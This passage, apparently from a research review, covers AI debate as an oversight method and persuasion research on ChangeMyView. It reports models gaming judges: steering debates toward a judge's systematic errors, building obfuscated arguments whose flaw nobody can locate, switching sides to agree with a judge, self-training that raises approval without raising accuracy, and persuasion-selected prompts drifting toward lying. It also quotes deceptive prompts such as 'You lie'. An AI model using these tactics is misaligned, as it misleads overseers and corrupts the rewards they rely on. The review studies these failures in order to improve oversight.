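An opponent was more useful for preventing judges from approving wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a lone consultant about as readily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

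Debate didn't improve overall accuracy in this comparison. The model had chosen correctly on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, so a judge that always agreed with it would have done well. Overall accuracy understates the importance of false approvals in training, though, because each one rewards the model for a mistake.

A newer experiment suggests that debate can help even when no information is hidden from the judge, but not reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems in which one model proposed a solution and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no difference in the other two. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement brought no measurable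 improvement, much as extra rounds had not helped the best judge of the stories.

### Selecting for persuasion instead of truth

When the right answers are available, debaters can be rewarded for helping the judge find them instead of for winning. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared these two rewards in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They again used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, but changed the debaters' instructions instead of choosing between their arguments. They began with 35 short prompts in seven categories, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they generally discarded the worse half of the prompts in each category and had a language model write new ones based on the survivors. They repeated this for 20 generations.

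In one condition, a prompt scored well if it won debates. In the other, a pair of prompts scored well if the judge reached the right answer, whichever debater had argued for it. The researchers then took the 15 best performers from each condition and compared their accuracy on the questions used for selection with their accuracy on new ones. A large drop in accuracy on the new questions would mean the prompts had become too specialised to the original ones.

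The drop was smaller with selection for persuasion in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest difference was 13.94 percentage points. On new questions, the prompts selected for persuasion were often at least as accurate as those selected for truth.

This is some evidence that rewarding persuasion need not make judges less accurate in a debate with hidden text. However, the largest difference came from the smallest model with three questions for selection and three for testing, so few that prompts can easily do well by chance. With 100 questions, the drop was within about three points of zero in both conditions for all three model sizes, and selection for truth did slightly better for one of them. A small drop also doesn't show high accuracy, because a prompt that does equally badly on old and new questions has no drop.

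Reedi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's rating for persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy on new questions. They calculated it for one model with ten questions and included a category of deliberately inept prompts, for which they kept the worst performers instead of the best. These bad prompts probably produced both unpersuasive debaters and confused judges, which would strengthen the correlation. It may be weaker evidence about whether the most persuasive of the good debaters were also the most helpful.

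In one run, rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The original deception prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". Later versions told the debater to present itself as the leading authority and to emphasise that experts agreed. We can't tell from a prompt's category how often the debater made false claims or whether those claims swayed the judge. Still, the result suggests that selecting for persuasion can favour deceptive instructions, even in an experiment where more persuasive prompts were associated with more accurate judges. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't select for persuasion alone.

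### Arguing for what a model believes

The experiments so far count arguing for a wrong answer as lying, but a debater who believes the wrong answer isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models argue better for positions they believe in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They used moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and counted a model as holding a belief if it kept giving the same answer when they repeated and reworded the question. This left 145 questions on which all four models had stable views.

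All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI.

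The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. The judge was a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in debates it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing and however they argued. If it tended to share the debaters' views, they would win more often when defending those views, even with worse arguments. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models.

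Another of their findings is a problem for the original debate game, in which debaters choose their own answers. When Carro and colleagues described a judge who disagreed with a model and let the model pick a side, it often switched to the judge's side. Without such a description, models rarely abandoned their own view. If both debaters switched, neither would argue against the judge's existing view.

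These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't measure accuracy. The same group later measured it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where debate without hidden text made human judges more accurate but gave mixed results with AI judges. Even if the advantage found in the earlier experiment is real, a model would have it when defending any sincere belief, true or false, so it would help a judge only when the model is right.

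## The case that it depends on what the judge can check

Model judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did best when debaters could only show them verified quotes, and worst when debaters could only argue. People who hold the third position see this contrast as central to the dispute, because they expect approval to track accuracy only when the judge can check the point that decides the question. An opponent who points out a mistake doesn't help if the judge doesn't recognise it as one.

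Debate is supposed to lead the judge to a point that is easier to check than the whole problem. It will fail if the debaters can't find that point, or if the judge checks it and gets it wrong.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob beat Alice because he could always tell which half of the range contained the false count. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, which is called the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a long, many-part argument that both debaters know is incorrect, although neither can confidently point to the faulty step.

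Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. Both have run such a test and know this number isn't prime, but Alice claims it is. She splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. If there is exactly one divisor below the square root, one of her million claims is false. To find out which, the debaters would have to find the divisor, which can be far too hard for a number this large.

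Bob has to challenge one range, and he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the one with the flaw. If he picks any other, the debate moves to a true claim, which Alice can defend honestly. She doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

The judge could reject long arguments that nobody can check in full. But Alice's argument would look the same if the number really were prime, so this rule would also exclude sound arguments. In this example, Bob could explain the quick test to the judge instead. Other disputes may have no such shortcut, as when an expert can tell from experience that a design won't work but can't say which part will fail. A dishonest debater could also create the difficulty on purpose, for example by breaking a simple arithmetic claim into parts that depend on very hard problems (Guan and Hou, 2026, *When Debate Fails*).

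### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one to break down further, and the process repeats until they reach a claim simple enough to check. The prover gains by picking claims where the estimator's probability is wrong, so the estimator does best by giving accurate probabilities.

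If Bob is the estimator, he can give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a divisor and still maintain that Alice's overall claim is false. Alice doesn't know which range contains the divisor either, so she can't exploit his uncertainty, and she no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

The protocol has a drawback when the number really is prime and Alice is honest. Bob can give the same probabilities as before. Alice can pick any range and show that it contains no divisor, but this only proves that Bob was off by one in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't make a large difference to the main claim.

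A short calculation shows why Alice's argument is unstable. Suppose the main claim is true only if all k smaller claims are true, and the estimator gives it a probability of one half or less. The chance that at least one smaller claim is false can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false. The estimator must therefore give at least one of them a chance of being false of

1 / (2k) or more

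To reject a conclusion that rests on ten smaller claims, the estimator has to doubt one of them by at least 5%. An honest prover can pick that claim and show that the doubt was misplaced. With a million claims, doubting each by 0.00005% is enough. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that has few steps or still holds if a step is weak.

The guarantee also depends on the prover being able to break a true claim into parts that the final checker can judge correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. Prover-estimator debate can't establish such truths, because they don't follow from a series of small deductions. The guarantee also requires the estimator to play close to its best strategy, which real training may not achieve. When Guan and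 Hou trained small language models on the protocol, they did not get truthful debaters.

### Judges who keep making the same mistake

The judge may still get the final check wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training because they don't consistently reward any one tactic. Systematic mistakes, such as repeatedly accepting claims that appeal to a common bias or emotion, consistently reward debaters for using the tactics that cause them.

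A judge can be accurate on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a judge would answer 99% of the possible final questions correctly and would always get the other 1% wrong. A dishonest debater would rarely win if the final question were random. But debaters influence which question the judge has to settle, and a debater trained to win could learn to steer every debate towards the 1%. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, compare this to finding a "bug" in the judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) warn in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win this way. Developers who tested the judge on randomly chosen questions would see 99% accuracy and might not notice the danger.

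An honest opponent can try to explain the judge's mistake, but this only works if the judge can follow the explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Because these debates were all selected as failures, we can't estimate from them how often judges ignore a sound objection, but they do show that a debater can find the decisive flaw and still lose.

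The logic problems were at least simple enough for the judge to understand. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge can't understand. A judge might then be unable to tell a sound objection from an empty one, even after reading both carefully.

### A few fact-checks can be worse than none

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which letting the judge check some facts didn't help, though it should have if judges go wrong because they can't check the facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized language model, were given a description of a fictional world and debated a question about it, with one arguing for a wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the description but could use another model to check whether it supported particular statements. The judge was either a third copy of the same model or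 a much smaller one.

| Fact-checks allowed | Wins for the wrong answer, larger judge | Wins for the wrong answer, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Most of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading fact-checks. In one debate, the description said that a state had paid a penalty, but not whether it had disputed it. The judge asked whether the state had paid "without dispute", and the checking model answered no, which made the honest debater look wrong. The smaller judge usually went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and taking this as a reason to believe the rest. The fact-checks helped only if they were reliable and the judge checked the facts that mattered.

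The larger judge chose wrongly in fewer than 2% of debates even without any fact-checks, which doesn't fit the third position well. But the experiment didn't measure how often the judge would have picked the right answer without a debate, so some of the questions may have been easy. The dishonest debater was also instructed to argue for a wrong answer and had not trained against this judge. The result for 20 fact-checks comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other figures.

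### When a critic helps the judge

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues gives more direct evidence about what a judge must be able to do. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The proposer and critic were copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same developer.

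Elasky and colleagues compared debate with having the proposer defend its solution unopposed. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything does badly. They also reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge did its own check, no critic | Judge did its own check, with critic |
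|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions. The small differences in the last two rows are consistent with no effect.

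Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, or barely better. Second, the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to verify. In the same two pairings, the judges checked far less once there was a critic and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony.

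When both conditions held, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. On programming problems, adding a second model to defend the solution did not have the same effect, which suggests the benefit came from the independent criticism and not from the extra computation.

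The two conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone. In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's own, so a judge that simply copied the critic would have scored about the same. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check for themselves. The critic in this experiment wasn't trained to win, but if developers trained one to win, it would be important to know for certain that the judge was checking, because a judge that copied the critic would reward it for being convincing.

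### When the judge sees the answer first

Without a critic, even a judge that could find the right answer may accept a wrong one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, write several answers to each problem in a set of grade-school math problems. The model then judged its own answers without an answer key, and Zhou trained it to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

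These are easy problems for the model, but Zhou had kept accuracy low by making it answer without its usual step-by-step reasoning. This matters because accuracy limits how far approval can exceed it. If c is the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − c) × f − c × m

The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, 1 − c. After self-play, the gap was about 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.80. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88 before training, and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong.

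After self-play, Llama and Gemma models, from other developers, also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the training didn't just exploit the quirks of one judge. On a panel where all three judges had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed, up from 44% before training. The figure rose to 73% when Zhou trained the model to satisfy the whole panel. Rewarding correct answers instead did not inflate the judge's approval and made the model slightly more accurate, so Zhou attributes the problem to the judge's reward, not the training method. With the judge's reward, approval rose but accuracy barely changed, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

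Zhou found that telling the judge to recompute the answer helped only a little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, that fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the model's answer in both cases. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring. On this account, the model's answer still influences a judge that is told to recompute, and committing to an answer first prevents this.

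Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. When Zhou used this version as the reward in a further training run, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model became no more accurate.

### If the judge cannot solve the problem

Committing first worked because the judge could do the mathematics. The judge solved about 93% of the problems alone, while the model it was judging solved about 20%. Supervisors of advanced AI systems will often face the reverse situation, where the model can solve problems they can't.

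Zhou proves a limit on how often a judge that commits independently can approve a wrong answer. It does so only if it has made the same mistake itself, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the judge's accuracy is measured on the problems that the model got wrong. A judge that solves 93% of them will accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. If it solves only 30%, the limit is 70%, which guarantees very little. The actual figure might be much lower, because two models can make different mistakes. But training would then reward the model for making the same mistakes as the judge. Such a judge would also reject most right answers, because they wouldn't match its own.

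In Zhou's experiment with programming problems, the remedy failed for a weak judge. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. When the smallest judge wrote its own program first, the gap between its approval and the programs' actual success rate grew from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its own programs were wrong. For a larger judge, the gap shrank from 0.378 to 0.227. The remedy also works best when there is a single final answer to compare, which most arguments on ChangeMyView don't have.

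A critic can help a judge where committing to a full solution can't. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%, yet both became considerably better judges when they heard from a critic. Checking whether a rule fits a grid is much easier than discovering the rule. A judge might therefore combine the two methods by waiting until the debate has narrowed to one step, and working out that step before reading what either side says about it. Neither Zhou nor Elasky and colleagues tested this combination, and it would still depend on the debaters finding a step the judge can check.

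When there is no such step, the judge can at least express uncertainty. Michael and colleagues asked judges for the probability that each answer was correct, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied. They argue that debate should still be useful when it can't settle a question, as long as judges aren't confidently wrong. If the reward depends on that probability, neither debater gains much from a claim that nobody can check when the judge stays near 50%.

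## What wins arguments in an online debate community

Many disputes on ChangeMyView have no known correct answer, so posters are often in much the same position as a judge who can't check the decisive point. The forum's records show what people find convincing when they have little besides the argument to go on.

Most research on these records starts from a collection that Tan and colleagues built, covering January 2013 to August 2015. They looked for patterns in 18,363 discussions, which contain over 1.1 million posts and replies by almost 70,000 people. They set aside 2,263 later discussions to test whether the patterns held.

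### Arriving early and knowing when to stop

In discussions that attracted at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The advantage remained when Tan and colleagues counted only people new to the forum, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because regular users see new posts sooner and argue better. Perhaps early challengers make the obvious points and leave later ones with little to add.

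Challengers who replied more than once to the same poster were also more likely to win, but only up to a point. When a challenger had replied five times, about one exchange in 3,000 ended in a delta, and none of the 129 exchanges with six or more replies did. Most posters who were open to the argument had probably conceded by then, so the low rate doesn't show that a fifth reply puts people off.

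Posters were more likely to change their minds when more people challenged them, although each extra challenger made less difference. To test whether numbers alone were persuasive, Tan and colleagues compared short lines of discussion with the same number of replies. Those with a single challenger changed the poster's mind more often than those with several. Posters therefore seem to benefit from hearing different arguments rather than several people pressing the same one. Alternatively, weak opening replies may attract more challengers.

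Deltas partly reflect factors unrelated to accuracy, such as the order in which replies are posted, even before we consider what the replies contain.

### Comparing two replies to the same post

Tan and colleagues compared each argument that won a delta with a losing argument about the same post. Comparing all winning replies with all losing ones instead would mostly have shown which posts and posters were easy to persuade. If a challenger replied several times in one exchange, the researchers treated those replies as a single argument.

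For each winner, they chose the losing argument whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary, ignoring very common words. They measured similarity as

words that appear in both replies / words that appear in either reply

If one reply uses 60 different words, the other uses 50 and they share 22, the similarity is 22/88, or 0.25. Two replies with similar vocabulary are likely to make similar claims, so they should differ mostly in how they make them. The researchers left out opening replies of fewer than 50 words, which were often questions instead of arguments. They ended up with 3,456 pairs for finding patterns and 807 for testing them.

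This design is good for studying style but limits what we can learn about accuracy. Suppose a reply wins because it contains a decisive fact that nobody else mentioned. The researchers would pair it with the most similar losing reply and compare their length, wording and layout, none of which would show that the fact mattered. Tan and colleagues deliberately left reasoning strategies for later work, because analysing them requires background knowledge and an understanding of what the replies mean.

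### How the winning replies were written

The winning replies were longer. Their content words, which carry the subject matter, differed more from the post's, while their function words, such as "the" and "of", were more similar. Winning replies also used calmer language and more links, hedges (phrases such as "it could be the case"), paragraphs, italics and bullet lists.

Always picking the longer of two opening replies would identify the winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measures of how much a reply's vocabulary overlapped with the post's, which Tan and colleagues call interplay features, predicted the winner about 65% of the time. Adding all the other features barely improved the predictions.

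But a longer reply has more of almost everything, including links and hedges. Tan and colleagues didn't have enough data to match the pairs for both vocabulary and length, so they repeated the analysis after cutting the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

| Winning opening replies had | After cutting both replies to the same length |
|---|---|
| Less overlap with the post in content words | Still true |
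| More overlap with the post in function words | Reversed |
| More links | Still true |
| Calmer words | Still true |
| More hedges | No longer significant |
| More paragraphs, italics and bullet lists | Not measurable |

With replies cut to equal length, length could no longer predict the winner, but the interplay features still identified it about 64% of the time. Features that pass this test seem to reflect more than length. Tan and colleagues warn that a feature may fail the test and still matter, because cutting a reply can remove its best evidence or leave an argument unfinished.

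Chen and colleagues reached similar results with a different subset of the same collection. They used 3,016 pairs in which the winning opening reply had earned its delta without further discussion, and estimated the effects of nine features together. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature is associated with winning. Length had the highest odds ratio (1.46), followed by links (1.16) and new wording (1.15). Assertive words such as "certainly" and "nothing" were also associated with winning (1.07), while the effect of formatting just missed statistical significance.

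The result for assertive words is hard to reconcile with the earlier one for hedges. Winning challengers may be tentative about some points and firm about others. But the hedging result did not hold after the cut, so it may have appeared only because longer replies contain more hedges.

Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features cause people to change their minds. A challenger who knows a subject well may write more, link to more sources and win because the argument is better. If so, adding words and links to a weak argument wouldn't help it win. To test this, researchers would have to change one feature while keeping the argument the same.

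### Conceding, empathising and giving reasons

Freeborn and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in replies from the same collection, because word counts can't show whether a reply concedes a point or attacks one. The models first described each reply's strategies in free text, producing more than 1,700 phrases. The researchers used another model to group these into ten categories, revised the categories by hand, and had a model label the replies again. They then estimated how each strategy related to winning a delta, holding the others constant.

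| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

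A positive coefficient means the strategy was associated with winning. The other three categories, which include redefining terms and offering alternative perspectives, had no significant association with winning. We can't convert the coefficients directly into changes in the odds of winning because the analysis also lets a strategy's effect depend on a language model's forecast of the outcome.

These results partly support the view that approval depends more on manner than substance. Agreeable replies did well, and replies that reasoned or pointed out flaws did worse. But deflection did worst of all, so posters don't seem to reward evasion. Emotional appeals made no clear difference, though this category combines emotional language with personal attacks, which could have opposite effects.

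The labels are a weakness. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that people checked them only to a limited extent, and that the reasoning label may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. The category for challenging arguments includes both pointing out flaws and dismissing what someone said. A careful rebuttal and a sneer could therefore get the same label, so we can't tell from the negative coefficient which of them loses.

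Musi and colleagues got a different result when they had experts and crowdworkers label concessions by hand. The labellers decided whether words such as "but" and "however" introduced a concession, as in "you're right about the cost, but it would still save lives". Across more than 3,000 such cases in the matched pairs, concessions were almost equally common in winning and losing arguments.

The two studies measure slightly different things, since the machine-labelled category also includes offering compromises and finding common ground. Musi and colleagues compared arguments about the same post, while Freeborn and colleagues pooled replies from many discussions. A friendly discussion with an open-minded poster may produce both more concessions and more deltas, even if the concessions persuade nobody. The analysis accounts for such differences only through the language model's forecast, which,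 even after adjustment, was slightly worse than predicting the average success rate every time.

Concessions may affect onlookers more than the person whose view is in question. In a preliminary analysis of comments on Yahoo News, Musi and colleagues found more concessions in comments that crowdworkers labelled persuasive. The crowdworkers judged whether a comment sounded persuasive or was trying to persuade, and nobody knew whether it had changed anyone's mind. The program that identified the concessions also made many mistakes, so the evidence is weak.

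### Why links help when evidence seems to hurt

Tan and colleagues found that links were associated with winning, but Freeborn and colleagues found that the label for reasoning and evidence was associated with losing. Both studies used the same collection of discussions, so a difference between communities can't explain why their results differ.

Part of the answer is how Freeborn and colleagues define their categories. They put citing evidence and quoting sources under credibility, which had a coefficient close to zero. Their category for reasoning and evidence includes data and statistics, but also analogies and general appeals to logic. Credibility is therefore the closest match to posting a link, and it shows no clear effect in their study, rather than a negative one.

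When Chen and colleagues had a language model classify replies on the forum, about 97% appealed to reason, either alone or together with emotion or the writer's credibility. A label that fits almost every reply can't separate winners from losers very well, and small differences in how a model applies it could change the result. The negative coefficient is also weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.029 suggests, because Freeborn and colleagues tested ten strategies. A standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005.

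The choice of comparison could even make evidence appear to hurt a challenger's chances when it helps. Tan and colleagues found that posts about governments and countries were among the hardest to win, while posts about food were among the easiest. As an invented example, suppose challengers wrote 1,000 replies on each subject and evidence helped slightly on both.

| Subject | Replies with evidence | Share that won | Replies without evidence | Share that won |
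|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 800 | 12% | 200 | 10% |
| Food | 200 | 33% | 800 | 30% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 16.2% | 1,000 | 26% |

Evidence makes replies more persuasive within each subject, but it appears to make them less persuasive when we combine the subjects, because people use it most on the subjects where persuasion is hardest. The positive result for links is more trustworthy than the negative one for evidence because it comes from comparing replies to the same post, which avoids this problem.

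But more links don't necessarily mean better evidence. Tan and colleagues counted links without checking whether the pages supported the claims. Links to commercial (.com) sites predicted success at least as well as links to university (.edu) sites, perhaps because they were much more common. According to an earlier study described in *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022), people on the forum also often support their arguments with personal experience, which readers can't check, especially in discussions of domestic politics.

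Freeborn and colleagues offer another explanation of why direct challenges fail. People interpret new evidence based on their other beliefs, such as which sources they trust, so two reasonable people can disagree more after seeing the same facts. Concession and empathy may help by establishing some agreement first, which makes the poster more willing to consider the evidence.

### The reader's existing views

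The text of a reply only partly explains whether it changes the poster's view. Chen and colleagues asked eight language models, including GPT-5.5, to predict whether individual replies would do so. The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, only a little better than guessing, since half of the replies had changed the poster's view.

It is also hard to tell from a post how open its author is. When Tan and colleagues asked people which of two posters had changed their mind, they did no better than chance. A statistical model did only slightly better on a related task. According to the model, posters who wrote "I" were more likely to change their minds and those who wrote "we" were less likely to, perhaps because "we" ties a view to a group.

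Approval depends partly on whether readers share the writer's politics. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) studied 67,315 debates on debate.org, a site where two people argue and readers vote by scoring both sides on their arguments, sources, conduct and spelling. Readers also say what they believed before and after the debate, and many list their political and religious views in their profiles.

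For debates between a liberal and a conservative, the researchers tried to predict which debater a reader would give more points to. For debates between people with different religious views, they tried to predict which debater had won over a reader who changed their mind. The figures below cover debates on all subjects.

| What the prediction used | Who got more points | Who changed a reader's mind |
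|---|---|---|
| The more common winning side | 51.8% | 57.3% |
| Best language feature | 56.9% | 61.0% |
| Reader's similarity to each debater | 74.0% | 63.0% |
| Similarity and language | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Readers' existing views mattered far more to how they awarded points than anything the researchers measured in the text. In political debates, predictions based on comparing a reader's ideology with the debaters' were correct 80.4% of the time. Predictions based on the text alone could have been right at most 75.4% of the time, because readers of the same debate often disagreed.

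Among readers who changed their minds, shared views had much less of an advantage over language. The two groups faced different kinds of disagreement, so the comparison isn't exact. But points resemble upvotes, while a change of mind is closer to a delta, so deltas are probably better evidence of what an argument achieved. If developers train a reward model on votes, it may learn what voters already believed.

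A shared ideology can lead people to the truth or away from it. Freeborn and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, gave conflicting testimony. In later polling, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. A speaker who won the approval of one party's supporters would therefore have learned little about which account was true.

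Prior beliefs also affect how strongly people respond to arguments. In *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) asked people for their views on subjects such as gun control and climate change before and after they read either a balanced summary by professional writers or a factual or emotional exchange from an online forum. People who began near the middle changed their views more than those who began with extreme ones. Balanced summaries changed people's views more than either kind of exchange, and factual and emotional exchanges had about the same effect overall.

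"Factual" here describes the style of an exchange and doesn't mean anyone had checked the facts. In one "factual" exchange, someone just asserts that plenty of history supports their claim. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without reading anything, so we can't tell how much people's answers would have shifted anyway.

Personality affected which style worked. Knowing people's personalities helped predict their responses to emotional exchanges, but helped much less with factual ones and hardly at all with balanced summaries. People who were more open to experience or more conscientious seemed to respond more to emotional arguments. An argument that does well with an average audience may therefore fail with particular readers.

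Prior beliefs can also change how much an argument helps people judge questions with known answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on COVID-19 claims, hearing a debate instead of a single consultant improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views but only 4.7% among sceptics.

### Reputation

On ChangeMyView, a user's past deltas are public, and readers may give more weight to someone who has won many. This effect is hard to measure because people with good reputations may simply argue better. *Influence via Ethos* addresses this problem using seven years of data on more than a million debates from an argumentation platform that records successful persuasion.

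Some people had faced less competition in their earlier debates, so they could build a better reputation without being more skilled. The researchers used this difference to separate reputation from ability, and used language models to account for the text of each argument. They found that ten extra reputation points raised the chance of persuading someone by 31% relative to the platform's average. If the average were 1%, for example, the chance would rise to 1.31%.

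This is stronger causal evidence than the studies of wording provide, though it assumes that past competition affects later success only through reputation. The effect also varied with the argument's content, in a way consistent with people using reputation as a shortcut when they have too much to take in. But this kind of reputation measures how often someone has persuaded people, not how often they were right.

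### Whether winning replies are more accurate

None of these studies compared the accuracy of winning and losing replies, and there doesn't seem to be a published comparison for ChangeMyView. It should be possible to make one using the sample from Chen and colleagues, in which about 630 posts defended factual claims. Fact-checkers could compare the claims in each pair of replies without knowing which reply had won.

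Researchers would also have to check whether the original post was right, because a successful challenge to a correct view can make the poster less accurate. Suppose 100 people post factual claims and 60 of them are wrong. If 30% of each group abandon their view, 18 people lose a false belief and 12 lose a true one. The number who hold a false belief falls even though the posters can't tell good challenges from bad ones. A fair test would therefore measure whether challengers win more often against false views than against true ones.

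Until someone runs such a test, we can only consider how each predictor might relate to accuracy, and how easily a language model could produce it without being accurate.

| Predictor | Possible connection with accuracy | How a model could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Readers can check the source | Cite a page that doesn't support the claim |
| New content words | The reply may supply a missing fact | Add an invented or irrelevant detail |
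| Length | There is more room for evidence | Repeat or pad the argument |
| Hedges and concessions | The writer may be recognising real limits | Qualify points that don't matter |
| Calm language | The writer may have weighed the issue fairly | Change only the tone |
| Assertive language | The writer may know the subject | Sound certain about everything |
| Formatting | None, though it may make claims easier to check | Add bullet points |
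| Shared views | Depends on whether the audience is right | Adopt the reader's opinions |
| Reputation | Past success may partly reflect knowledge | Claim expertise |
| Early arrival | None | Nothing in the text to imitate |

Links, new content and length are the features most plausibly connected with accuracy. They may be useful signs of it in human replies partly because they take effort. Someone who has to find a source and write several paragraphs may give up if the evidence isn't there. A language model can easily write a long, calm and well-organised reply, so these features could stop indicating accuracy once developers reward a model for them. The same problem arose with the self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps, because their reward matched the goal only in ordinary driving.

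Unlike the other features, links let readers catch false claims, but only if someone opens them. If readers are impressed by a link without opening it, a model gets as much approval for citing a bad source as for citing a good one.

The forum's evidence shows that approval depends on things other than accuracy, including timing, reputation and shared views. It doesn't show that approval and accuracy conflict, because readers influenced by these things may still prefer true arguments on average.

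### Two readings of concession and calm

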